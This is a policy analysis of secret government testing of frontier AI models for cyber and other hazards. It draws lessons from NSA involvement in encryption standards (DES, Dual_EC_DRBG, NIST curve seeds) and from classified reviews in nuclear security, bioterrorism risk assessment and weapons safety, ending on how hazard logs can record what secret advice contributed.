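The best defence of the arrangement is that no other agency could do the work. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and technical skill to red-team the top models and handle an encryption crisis. CAISI, with its small budget and vacant leadership, could not easily take over. This is a strong reason to have the NSA design and run the tests, but a weaker one for letting it also set the threshold and control the results. Cleared officials elsewhere could check both, and several proposals would bring in outside assessors.

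### What a developer can put in a safety case

After a classified review, a developer can describe its own actions but can often give only part of the evidence for the review's findings. The table applies only if no secrecy rule or agreement stops the developer from mentioning the review.

| Statement in the safety case | Evidence the developer could show | What a reader still could not check |
|---|---|---|
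| The government had access to this version for 30 days | Submission records and details of the version | Which tests the government ran |
| Government testers found a weakness, and we fixed it | The change, with the developer's own tests before and after | Whether the testers found other weaknesses |
| The model is not a covered frontier model | The government's answer | The threshold and how close the model came to it |
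| The model gives little help with cyberattacks | The developer's unclassified tests | Whether the classified tests gave a different result |
| The government licensed the model | None, because section 3 creates no licence | Whether officials informally objected or agreed to the release |

A confirmed answer of "not covered" would mean only that the model fell below one threshold for cyber capabilities on the day of the decision. It would not show that the model is safe, since it would not address biological, chemical or nuclear hazards and might no longer hold after further training. A covered model could still be safe enough for a particular use if the developer had good safeguards and restricted access.

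Developers may also treat the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no hazard. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the reviewers would be to report a hazard if there were one. They would need to test for it, detect it and then decide to tell the developer. A review that was 80% reliable at each step would report the hazard only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that its model has a serious cyber hazard that its own tests missed. If the review would report such a hazard 90% of the time and never raises false alarms, hearing nothing reduces the suspicion to about 2%. With a reporting rate of 50%, the suspicion falls only to 11%, and with a rate of 10%, only to 18%. The developer cannot tell which rate applies, because the tests and the decisions about what to share are secret. It can record in its safety case that it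 received no warning, but it has no sound basis for deciding how much that should lower its estimate of the risk.

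## What happened when public encryption standards relied on secret advice?

Civilian officials relied on the NSA's unexplained judgement long before they began testing AI. NIST, which now houses CAISI, and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, have published encryption standards for ordinary government and business use since the 1970s. The NSA often helped, and several of the standards contained choices that nobody would explain in public. Some of the explanations have since become public, so outsiders can now judge how good the secret advice was.

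### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages sent to and from cash machines. IBM took technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the government adopted the resulting design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole method but not the reasons behind it. Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave those reasons 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

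DES scrambles a 64-bit block of text in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round it mixes part of the key into half of the block and passes the result through eight S-boxes, fixed tables that each replace six bits with four. The cipher's security depends mostly on the S-boxes, because the rest of it is linear and a wholly linear cipher is trivial to break. Critics suspected that the unexplained numbers in these tables hid a weakness.

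The numbers were there to resist an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, which works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way.
2. Mixing in the key does not change the difference between the two messages. If ⊕ stands for comparing bits and writing 1 where they differ, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, and the key k drops out.
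3. An S-box turns some input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would. In one DES table, the input difference 110100 leads to the output difference 0010 for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where a perfectly even table would give 2.
4. The attacker works out the likeliest chain of differences through all the rounds. When a pair of encrypted messages ends with the predicted difference, it gives away bits of the key.

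IBM's designers made such chains very unlikely. They allowed no output difference to occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that a chain passes through cuts its probability to a quarter or less. They also arranged the wiring so that a small change spreads, which forces a chain through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over 12 rounds, a chain passes through at least about 19 S-boxes, so its probability is at most about (1/4)^19, which is less than one in 270 billion.

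Academic researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out the attack only in the late 1980s. They estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's machine. They wrote in their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that Coppersmith had told them IBM's team knew of the method in 1974. According to Coppersmith, the team kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed a powerful way of breaking other countries' ciphers.

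Coppersmith acknowledged that he had a stake in defending DES. But anyone can check his main point by running the attack against the published tables and measuring how well they resist it.

The critics had a better case in a separate dispute over the length of the key. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in an outside review of NIST's work, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), that the NSA had pressed to cut the key from the 64 bits first proposed to 56, which made searching every possible key 256 times faster. Felten knew of no technical reason for the cut, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast, and NIST had no written record of the decision. Another reviewer, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, was more forgiving. He compared DES with the 128-bit IBM cipher it grew out of and noted that a shorter key suited the limited chips of the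 time.

Searching every key became practical by the mid-1990s. NIST did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the NSA's role and published an *Unclassified Summary* in April 1978. It kept the full study classified, so sceptics could not examine the evidence behind the summary. They could judge for themselves whether the key was long enough by counting the possible keys and guessing how fast computers would improve, but to judge the S-boxes they would have needed an attack that no public researcher had yet found.

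### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. Someone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages, however strong the cipher is. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators. The NSA had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, along with the two constants, P and Q, that the generator used.

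P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose solutions can be added to give further solutions. It is easy to compute sP, the result of adding P to itself s times, but working backwards from sP to s is thought to be infeasible on a large curve.

The generator keeps a secret number s. It calculates the point sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate. It then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP and repeats. Now suppose that whoever chose the constants started with Q, picked a secret number d, and set P = dQ. From a single block of output that person can recover sQ and multiply it by d:

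d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, and anyone who knows it can predict everything the generator produces from then on. The only obstacle is that the generator drops 16 bits of each 256-bit coordinate, so an attacker has to try up to 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities, which any computer can do easily. Outsiders can't tell from P and Q whether anyone knows d, because finding it would mean solving the infeasible problem.

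Warnings came early. In October 2004 NIST staff asked a security company, Cygnacom, where the points had come from, and were told that the NSA had said not to discuss it. By 2005 members of the industry committee working on the generator knew that it could hide a back door. Two cryptographers, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, had filed a patent application that mentioned an "escrow key" and a way of choosing the points to avoid one. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the danger at a major cryptography conference, and the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

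Researchers had also shown in 2006 that the output was slightly biased, a basic fault in a random number generator. NIST could have fixed this by dropping more bits from each output. Each extra bit dropped would have doubled the number of possibilities a spy had to try, so a thorough fix would have closed the back door as well. The NSA said no fix was needed, and NIST accepted that.

NIST let users generate their own points, but the standard discouraged it, and products had to include the NSA's points to get official validation. The NSA argued that its points protected existing investment. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, called this argument very weak because two devices can communicate while using different generators.

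In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence public standards. Within days NIST advised against using the generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 removed it from its draft standard. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that few people had used the generator because experts had long been suspicious of it. Still, more than 50 officially validated products included it, and some versions of a commercial toolkit from the company RSA used it by default.

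Nobody has published d, so the back door remains unproven. Felten considered it highly likely, and the leaked programme, the refusal to explain the points and the resistance to a simple fix all support his view. He also stressed that such a back door makes users less safe from criminals and foreign spies as well as from the NSA.

### The 2014 review of NIST

NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The board recruited seven experts: Felten, Lipner, Preneel, Vint Cerf of Google, Ellen Richey of Visa, Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute. Federal rules on advisory bodies did not allow the seven to write a joint report, so each submitted a separate one.

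The reports put much of the blame on NIST's dependence on the NSA. Felten found that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" over Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on staff at the time, and its overworked cryptographers concentrated on the generators they understood. Lipner found no clear record of how NIST had dealt with objections, which made it hard to reconstruct the decisions later. Richey, who was not a cryptographer, pointed to insularity and recommended the kind of procedures that companies use to manage conflicts of interest.

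A 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA had not helped. It required a joint working group to review new techniques for their effect on national security before the public saw them, and a dispute could block a technique until the president settled it. Felten thought an NSA veto would have been improper, and that the 2010 version, which left out the blocking clause, was more consistent with the law.

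The experts disagreed about how closely NIST should work with the NSA. Preneel would ideally have ended NIST's legal duty to coordinate with the NSA. Lipner thought it would be shortsighted not to ask for the NSA's advice, but proposed that if NIST takes a secret NSA evaluation of a standard into account, it should also publish an unclassified evaluation whose results agree with the secret one. In July 2014 the Visiting Committee concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It recommended more expert staff, better records and more open competitions.

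NIST had already used such a competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES. It invited cryptographers from around the world to submit designs and attack each other's. Lipner called this approach best practice. It requires little trust in any adviser, because the evidence for the winner is public.

The review could not establish what the NSA had done because its scope excluded the agency's procedures. Preneel, who had not seen NIST's internal documents, wrote that NIST had been negligent but that he could not tell whether it had been complicit.

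NIST told the reviewers that it would acknowledge all of the NSA's contributions and authorship in its standards, and it hired an elliptic-curve specialist. NIST (2015) reported further changes to its methods and investments, and in March 2016 NIST completed a revised procedure for developing standards, which incorporated the committee's recommendations. These reforms make it easier to see where the NSA has contributed, but they do not require the agency to explain a contribution that rests on classified knowledge.

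### The elliptic-curve seeds

One of the standards that Felten examined contained another unexplained contribution. Since 2000 NIST had recommended a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. For some of these curves, the NSA had put a 20-byte number called a seed through a scrambling function, SHA-1, and calculated the curve from the result. Anyone could repeat the calculation to confirm that a seed produced its curve, but the NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

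Nobody can control the output of SHA-1, so the NSA could not have designed a weak curve and worked back to a seed, but it could have kept trying seeds until one produced a weak curve. Felten wrote that if the agency secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it would have needed about a million attempts to find one. He recommended that NIST generate new curves in public.

According to cryptographers' lore, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds from English sentences and later forgot the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the text was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a prize for the original sentences.

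In October 2026 an internal version of Claude found, in under half an hour, that the seeds came from an ordinary Unix random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from sentences. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a separate program that produces the same seeds. The seed of the curve P-256, for example, is the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

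The discovery greatly limits how many curves the NSA could have chosen from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26. If the NSA could also have picked any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time, it had about 2^30 options, or roughly a billion. The most detailed theory of a back door, from the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed 2^70 options, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out their method.

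A billion options would still have been enough to find a curve with a weakness that one in a million shares, as in Felten's example. An older argument against that possibility does not depend on the seeds. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) found it implausible that such a weakness had escaped more than 15 years of public research, and by now it would have escaped more than 25. The more common a weakness is, the harder it is to believe that only the NSA has noticed it. Together, the two arguments make a back door very unlikely.

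The generator produces about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA used, and Valsorda could not find the rule for skipping the others. A bug in the 1997 software is one possible explanation. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that the origin of most of the curves' base points, the fixed starting points for calculations, is also unknown. An innocent origin also does not protect a curve from new mathematical discoveries, such as the weaknesses in some internet encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026.

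The NSA could have avoided the suspicion with almost no effort by recording and publishing the clock readings. Instead, it appears to have lost the information, and the people involved misremembered it. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, while the industry prepares to replace both with methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

### How far the comparison with AI hazard lists holds

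The NSA's reputation was a poor guide to any particular piece of its advice. By 2005 cryptographers knew that the S-boxes of DES were sound, which gave NIST a reason to trust the agency's advice on Dual_EC_DRBG. After 2013 the Dual_EC_DRBG affair gave people a reason to distrust the agency's elliptic curves, which were probably fine. Even within DES, the unexplained S-boxes protected users, but the shorter key left them exposed. Likewise, if an agency was right about one hazard, an AI developer can't conclude from this that the agency's cleared expert is right about another.

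NIST staff told the 2014 reviewers that the staff had asked whether they thought Dual_EC_DRBG contained a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve a generator that could contain one. An AI developer that receives secret advice can similarly ask whether its safety case would survive if the advice were wrong. If an agency mistakenly recommends adding a hazard to the list, the developer wastes some time on tests and safeguards, but if it mistakenly recommends removing one, nobody may look at that hazard again. Advice to remove a hazard therefore needs much stronger evidence that others can check.

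NIST lacked elliptic-curve expertise and deferred to the NSA's conclusions. CAISSI may end up doing the same unless it can afford specialists able to challenge them.

The NSA stood to gain from a weak random number generator, and it has a similar conflict of interest when it reviews AI models for cyber hazards. But it is much harder to see what the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, would gain by leaving a route to a bomb off Anthropic's list. For nuclear hazards, an honest mistake or an omission forced by secrecy rules is more likely than sabotage.

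Explaining a choice is also riskier in some fields than in others. NIST could have generated new points for Dual_EC_DRBG at a public event without revealing any secret. A hazard list can't be generated this way, because its contents have to come from knowledge of real dangers. The DES S-boxes are the closest match, since explaining them would have taught other countries a method of attack. IBM could still publish the tables, so users got the protection without the explanation. A developer can similarly add a safeguard without saying which secret prompted it, but if the safeguard's details must also stay hidden, outsiders cannot test it as freely as they could test DES.

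The largest difference is that outsiders can examine an encryption standard more fully than a hazard list. A standard is fixed, public mathematics, and researchers anywhere can spend decades attacking it. That is how they rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and spotted the possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. They have nothing comparable to attack in a hazard list with a secret gap, and experiments to find the missing item could be dangerous or illegal.

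Outside scrutiny was also slow, even where it worked. The public learned the reasons for the S-boxes' design after 17 years and the origin of the seeds after 26. Developers release new AI models every few months, so a similar delay would leave a mistaken hazard list in use through dozens of releases.

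## How have secret risk assessments in nuclear safety and biodefence been reviewed?

Official studies of possible attacks and accidents resemble an AI hazard list more closely than an encryption standard does. They describe what people might do or how a complicated system might fail, and parts of them would help an attacker. Reviewers with access to secret files have still examined several of these studies and published their findings. Three American cases concern attacks on nuclear power plants, bioterrorism, and accidents with nuclear weapons.

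### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear plants in the United States. Since the late 1970s it has set a "design basis threat", a description of the attack that each plant's owner must prepare for. The NRC does not gather intelligence itself, so it relies on what other agencies send it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' public *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes, in general terms, well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives and are willing to die. They may split into several groups, have help from an employee, and use a vehicle bomb on land or water, or a cyberattack. The rule does not give the number of attackers, the size of the bombs or the full list of weapons.

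Those details are in separate documents, open only to cleared people with a need to know. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that followed the attacks of September 2001, explains that the documents draw largely on intelligence. They contain classified information or Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified details of nuclear security. The Commission can revise them without a new public rule if the changes stay within the public wording, which it loosened in 2007. The old text capped the attackers' weapons with the phrase "up to and including", but the new text has only "including". A reader of the public rule therefore cannot tell whether the threat described in the secret documents has since grown or shrunk.

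The NRC published a draft of the 2007 rule in November 2005 and received 919 public comments. Several commenters argued that plants should prepare for as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of September 2001. The NRC replied that one government report had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. It had considered both views in a statistical analysis of how many attackers to assume, but the commenters could not see the analysis or the number it produced.

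### What auditors found in the drafts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had the access the commenters lacked. For *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), its auditors compared the restricted threat of April 2003 with the NRC's summaries of the intelligence and with the Energy Department's equivalent for its own sites. They interviewed three of the four commissioners who had approved the April 2003 threat and watched three inspections with mock attacks. GAO published one version of its report and classified another.

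The auditors found the process generally logical. The number of attackers, for example, followed the staff's analysis of the size of terrorist cells around the world. But the weapons and the vehicle bomb had changed between drafts. The NRC's threat analysts had been collecting comments from the nuclear industry while they were still studying the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected to the size of the bomb, and the analysts reduced it to what the institute had proposed. They also dropped several weapons after the institute objected. The institute had estimated that defending against one weapon in the draft would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially and up to $2 million a year after that.

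The commissioners then removed two more weapons that their analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured training videos. The commissioners gave no reason in the document summarising the decision. In their written votes, one commissioner called the weapons typical of an "enemy of the United States", an adversary that plants do not have to defend against, and another asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope with them.

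NRC officials said the analysts' changes came from further study of the intelligence. Some changes were defensible; for example, terrorists had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the first draft. GAO said the process made it look as if the industry had swayed the analysts, but did not claim to have proved that it had. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what a private guard force can do, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria for judging this.

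A threat can be removed from such a list because it is unlikely or because defending against it would cost too much. The final list doesn't show the reason, so even a cleared reader who saw only that version could mistake a threat that was too expensive to defend against for an implausible one. GAO could tell the difference because it had the analysts' earlier recommendations and the commissioners' votes.

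According to GAO, the NRC changed its procedure: it required threat analysts to give senior managers an initial assessment before dealing with industry comments, and it had other branches collect those comments. Campaigners also challenged the 2007 rule in court, partly because it left out attacks from the air, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it over a partial dissent in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

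The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would change the requirements again. It would keep the design basis threat for power reactors but let owners of some stores of spent fuel choose rules that do not require them to defend against it. It would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each reactor site and halve tactical drills to two a year. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

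Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has long campaigned for stronger plant security, said the aim of the proposed changes was simply to save owners money. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he added that the NRC had recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. The threat analysts whose work GAO reviewed had been based in that office. The proposal is public, so outsiders can argue about its changes to guards and drills, but they cannot find out whether the NRC has also changed the number of attackers that plants must prepare for.

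### Environmental reviews with secret evidence

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects and to show the public that they have done so. An agency can consider secret evidence but may not be able to publish it. Two court cases tested how much of the duty remains when the evidence is secret.

*Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) concerned 48 Navy magazines that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny keeping any there. Campaigners wanted it to study the risk of a nuclear accident because three air facilities were nearby. An appeals court ordered the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" study that assumed the weapons were present.

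The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order. The Navy had to consider the environmental consequences if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at the site, but it could keep the resulting study secret. Finding out whether the Navy had made such a proposal would have exposed the secret, so the Court held that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the majority had understated what the public was still owed. He cited Defense Department rules requiring officials to put the secret parts of a study in classified annexes where feasible. Only cleared readers can see these annexes, so an agency can publish the rest of the study.

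The second case began when the NRC licensed a storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the environmental review to cover terrorist attacks. The NRC refused to consider such attacks at all, partly because it thought a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security issues.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the NRC could not refuse to study attacks as too speculative while it was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review because of them. The court also found that the NRC could examine likely weapons, weak points and releases of radiation without knowing the exact probability of an attack. It accepted that secrecy could limit what the public read, but saw no reason for the NRC to turn away information the public wanted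 to contribute.

NRC staff then did the missing study. They chose plausible attacks with the help of intelligence agencies and estimated that the nearest resident would receive less than 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for American radiation workers. The staff kept the attack scenarios secret. Because the estimate was low, Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff had ignored a fire in which the fuel and its zirconium casing burn and spread contamination widely.

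The group asked to see the evidence in a closed hearing. The NRC refused, although the group's lawyer and expert may well have held the necessary clearances. The Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011) because no law required such a hearing. The judges accepted that the NRC had considered the fire, since its staff had told the commissioners that the staff knew of the scenario and that it did not change their conclusion.

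The group had named a specific hazard that it believed was missing, and it received only an assurance in reply. The staff may have had excellent technical reasons for dismissing the fire. No one outside the NRC could test those reasons, although the group apparently had an expert qualified to try.

American courts disagree on whether agencies must study such attacks. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes how the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that the NRC could leave an airborne attack out of its review of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. Judges in the western states still follow the 2006 decision. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied it to a Navy site in San Diego and found that the Navy had met its obligations.

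### The bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked biological agents by the danger they posed as weapons. The assessment estimated the probability of each step in an attack, from the choice of agent to its release, and combined these probabilities with casualty estimates. A presidential directive required a new edition every two years. The results were classified because an attacker could learn from them which agents the government feared most and where its defences were weak.

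DHS asked the National Academies to review the method. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* records that DHS paid for the work under a contract, but that the Academies' governing board approved the project. The Academies also chose the committee, which included specialists in statistics, decision analysis and public health.

The National Research Council's final review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the assessment's results. It also found the probability models needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the available data could support. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

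Adding steps to a model of this type can make it look more thorough while making its answer less certain. If an analyst multiplies 15 probabilities, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the size of the error in the product depends on whether the individual errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 15 (2^√15 ≈ 15). If the errors all point the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of about 33,000 (2^15).

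The committee's most important objection was that the model did not represent terrorists as intelligent opponents. It assigned fixed probabilities to their choices, as an engineer might to the failure of a valve. But a terrorist who learns that the government has stockpiled a vaccine can choose a different disease.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 60% chance that attackers use agent A, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 40% chance that they use agent B, which would kill 8,000. The expected toll of an attack is 9,200 deaths. A vaccine then cuts deaths from A to 1,000. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls to 3,800, so the vaccine appears to reduce the risk by 59%. If the attackers know about the vaccine and switch to B, the toll is 8,000, a reduction of only 13%.

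Secrecy did not directly cause any of these faults. A statistician could have spotted the mistakes without knowing which biological agents worried the intelligence agencies, and the fixed probabilities would have been just as wrong in a public model. DHS could have published the equations with invented inputs, as in the example above, for anyone to check.

Secrecy mainly affected the quality of the data and the amount of outside scrutiny. Few modellers can see the intelligence files that hold some of the evidence about terrorists' plans, but much of the data shortage exists because there have been so few biological attacks to learn from. Classification also reduced the number of specialists who could check the calculations before the government began to rely on them. This may be why the mistakes survived, although unclassified models contain similar mistakes.

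The public could read the review but not the assessment. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) received a draft of the review in January 2008, about eight months before publication, for a formal security review, and also used the time to prepare a rebuttal (Department of Homeland Security, 2008). When the review came out, DHS posted it on its website with a letter of response and promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions of the assessment. DHS itself would decide which recommendations met that description. Readers without clearances could follow the dispute over method, but could not tell how much the errors had changed the ranking.

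### The Drell panel

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research that led to the laser, and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. All three had advised the government on secret programmes for years. They received classified briefings and published an unclassified report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, that December.

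The panel was mainly concerned with accidents such as fires, crashes and dropped missiles. A nuclear warhead uses chemical explosive to compress its plutonium. If that explosive goes off by accident, it can scatter plutonium over a wide area or, in the worst case, set off a nuclear explosion. Designers had to ensure that if the explosive detonated at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield larger than four pounds of TNT was no more than one in a million.

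Laboratories had long checked warhead designs with two-dimensional computer models. By 1990, faster computers could simulate an accident in three dimensions, and the results showed that the older models could be seriously misleading. The panel reported that some warheads had a higher risk of accidental nuclear explosion than officials had believed.

One of the panel's main worries was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood on runways ready to take off. A fuel fire could have engulfed both the aircraft and its warheads. Another was the W88 warhead on the Navy's new Trident II missile. The W88 contained a conventional explosive that is easier to set off than the "insensitive" explosive in some other warheads, and the warheads sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. A handling accident might therefore have set off the propellant and then the warheads.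 The Navy had accepted this design to save weight and gain range. The panel also found that many older weapons lacked modern electrical safety devices, and it called for stronger independent safety reviews.

Before the report came out, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had already ordered the SRAM-A off the alert bombers. He did so in June 1990, after the directors of the weapons laboratories raised concerns. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers themselves off alert in September 1991, and the Air Force had retired the missile by 1993. The end of the Cold War made both later steps much easier, so they were not due to the panel alone.

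The W88 stayed in service with its conventional explosive. The Navy reportedly reduced the danger by changing how crews load missiles and warheads, which cost far less than a new design would have. When the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, refurbished the W88 three decades later, it replaced the ageing explosive with new conventional explosive. In 1992, Congress had allowed up to 15 more nuclear tests before a planned ban, largely so that the laboratories could redesign existing warheads to add safety features, but the government never carried out those tests.

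The report clearly described the W88's hazards to Congress and the public without revealing how to build one. It explained which materials were dangerous, why the Navy had chosen them and how much performance would be lost with safer alternatives. Readers could disagree with the Navy's choice, but only those with a clearance could check the risk calculations.

### What helped reviewers find errors

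| | Design basis threat | Bioterrorism risk assessment | Nuclear weapons safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was secret | The number of attackers, bomb sizes and full list of weapons | The ranking of agents and the data behind it | Warhead designs and accident calculations |
| Who reviewed it | GAO, for Congress | A National Research Council committee, paid by DHS | Three cleared physicists, for a House committee |
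| Main finding | Officials dropped weapons without clear criteria, some after industry objections | Mathematical mistakes and a poor model of terrorists' choices | A higher risk of accidental explosion than officials had believed |
| What the public saw | A general rule and an unclassified audit | The review and the department's replies | An unclassified report |

Access mattered most in the case of the nuclear plants. GAO and Mothers for Peace both suspected problems in NRC threat assessments, and both had people able to judge them. GAO saw the files and could show exactly where the weapons were removed from the list. Mothers for Peace had to guess from a single radiation estimate that something had been left out. The two assessments were different, but GAO probably could not have reached its finding from the public rule alone.

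For the bioterrorism assessment, skill in statistics and decision analysis was probably more valuable than knowledge of the threat. DHS already had people with clearances, but its work still contained the mistakes. The Drell panel needed both access and expertise, because a reader who did not understand how explosives and plutonium behave would have learned little from the secret files.

All three reviews were independent in that the agency responsible for the assessment did not choose the reviewers or write their conclusions. The reviewers did not have to be complete outsiders. Foster had run one of the laboratories that designed the weapons, which might have made him protective of its work but also helped him understand it. DHS paid for a review in which the committee advised it to stop relying on its own assessment. The review's independence would have meant less if DHS could have chosen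 the committee or prevented publication.

Publishing a report probably helps more with fixing errors than with finding them. GAO's auditors could have traced the missing weapons just as well for a secret report. Publication gave Congress and outside critics a basis for holding the NRC to account, and it forced DHS to defend its method publicly. But the Navy kept the W88's explosive even after the danger was public.

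Others had already discovered most of the hazards the Drell panel described. Engineers at the weapons laboratories had pressed for better safety devices since the 1970s, and the laboratories had run the new simulations. The panel judged which warnings were serious and took them to Congress. Staff at an AI developer or experts at an agency could likewise already know of a hazard that has never reached the official list. A reviewer might find it faster by interviewing them than by searching for new hazards.

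These cases prove that reviewers can find serious errors in a secret assessment and explain them publicly without revealing the secrets. They are much weaker evidence that reviews with the same features usually succeed. All three are American, and they are well known because the reviewers found something and published it. Such a sample would leave out a cleared panel that missed a major hazard or whose report stayed secret. The reviewers also had access, skill and independence in every case, so three cases cannot show how much each of these contributed.

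Readers also can't tell from the reports how many errors the reviewers missed. An agency could roughly estimate this by giving the same files to two panels that do not talk to each other. If one panel found ten hazards and the other found eight, with four on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The panels would have found 14 between them, leaving about six undiscovered. The true number could well be higher, because a hazard that is hard for one panel to notice is usually hard for the other.

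## How can a hazard log record what a secret source contributed?

GAO's auditors could see how weapons had been removed from the nuclear plants' list because they could compare it with the analysts' earlier recommendations. An AI developer needs a similar record whenever an agency's secret advice changes its hazard log. The developer can usually record the original entry and the changes made after the advice, but whether it can record the reason depends on what the agency agrees to release.

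### What an agency can release

Secret reports from US intelligence agencies often include a passage for wider release. The agencies call it a tearline, after the line where someone could tear the page and hand over only the releasable part. Under the directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012), a tearline gives the substance of the secret report without identifying its sources or methods, and analysts must write it "for the broadest possible readership".

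The directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), replaced guidelines from 2004 and a 2007 policy on tearlines about "unevaluated" domestic threats. The 2007 policy suggests that agencies sometimes pass on a warning before they have assessed it, so a hazard log should record whether the agency has assessed the warning.

A developer that receives a tearline can't judge how reliable the source is. The analyst may also have cut details the developer's engineers need, because an analyst writing for a broad readership may not know that AI testers care most about which step defeats attackers and how skilled those attackers are. Another directive, ODNI's *ICD 208*, tells agencies to produce analysis that meets their customers' needs. AI developers are not the usual customers, but a developer that sends the agency precise questions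 is more likely to get a usable answer.

If even a tearline would reveal too much, the agency can offer a more general statement, such as "the model may help with attacks on industrial equipment". Such a statement is easy to release but hard to test. Suppose it covers 50 kinds of task, only one of which matters. If the developer spreads 100 test questions evenly across them, only two will concern that task. If the next model masters it, the total score will rise by at most two points. Chance alone can move a score near 50% by about ten points either way, so the developer could run the test for years without noticing the change.

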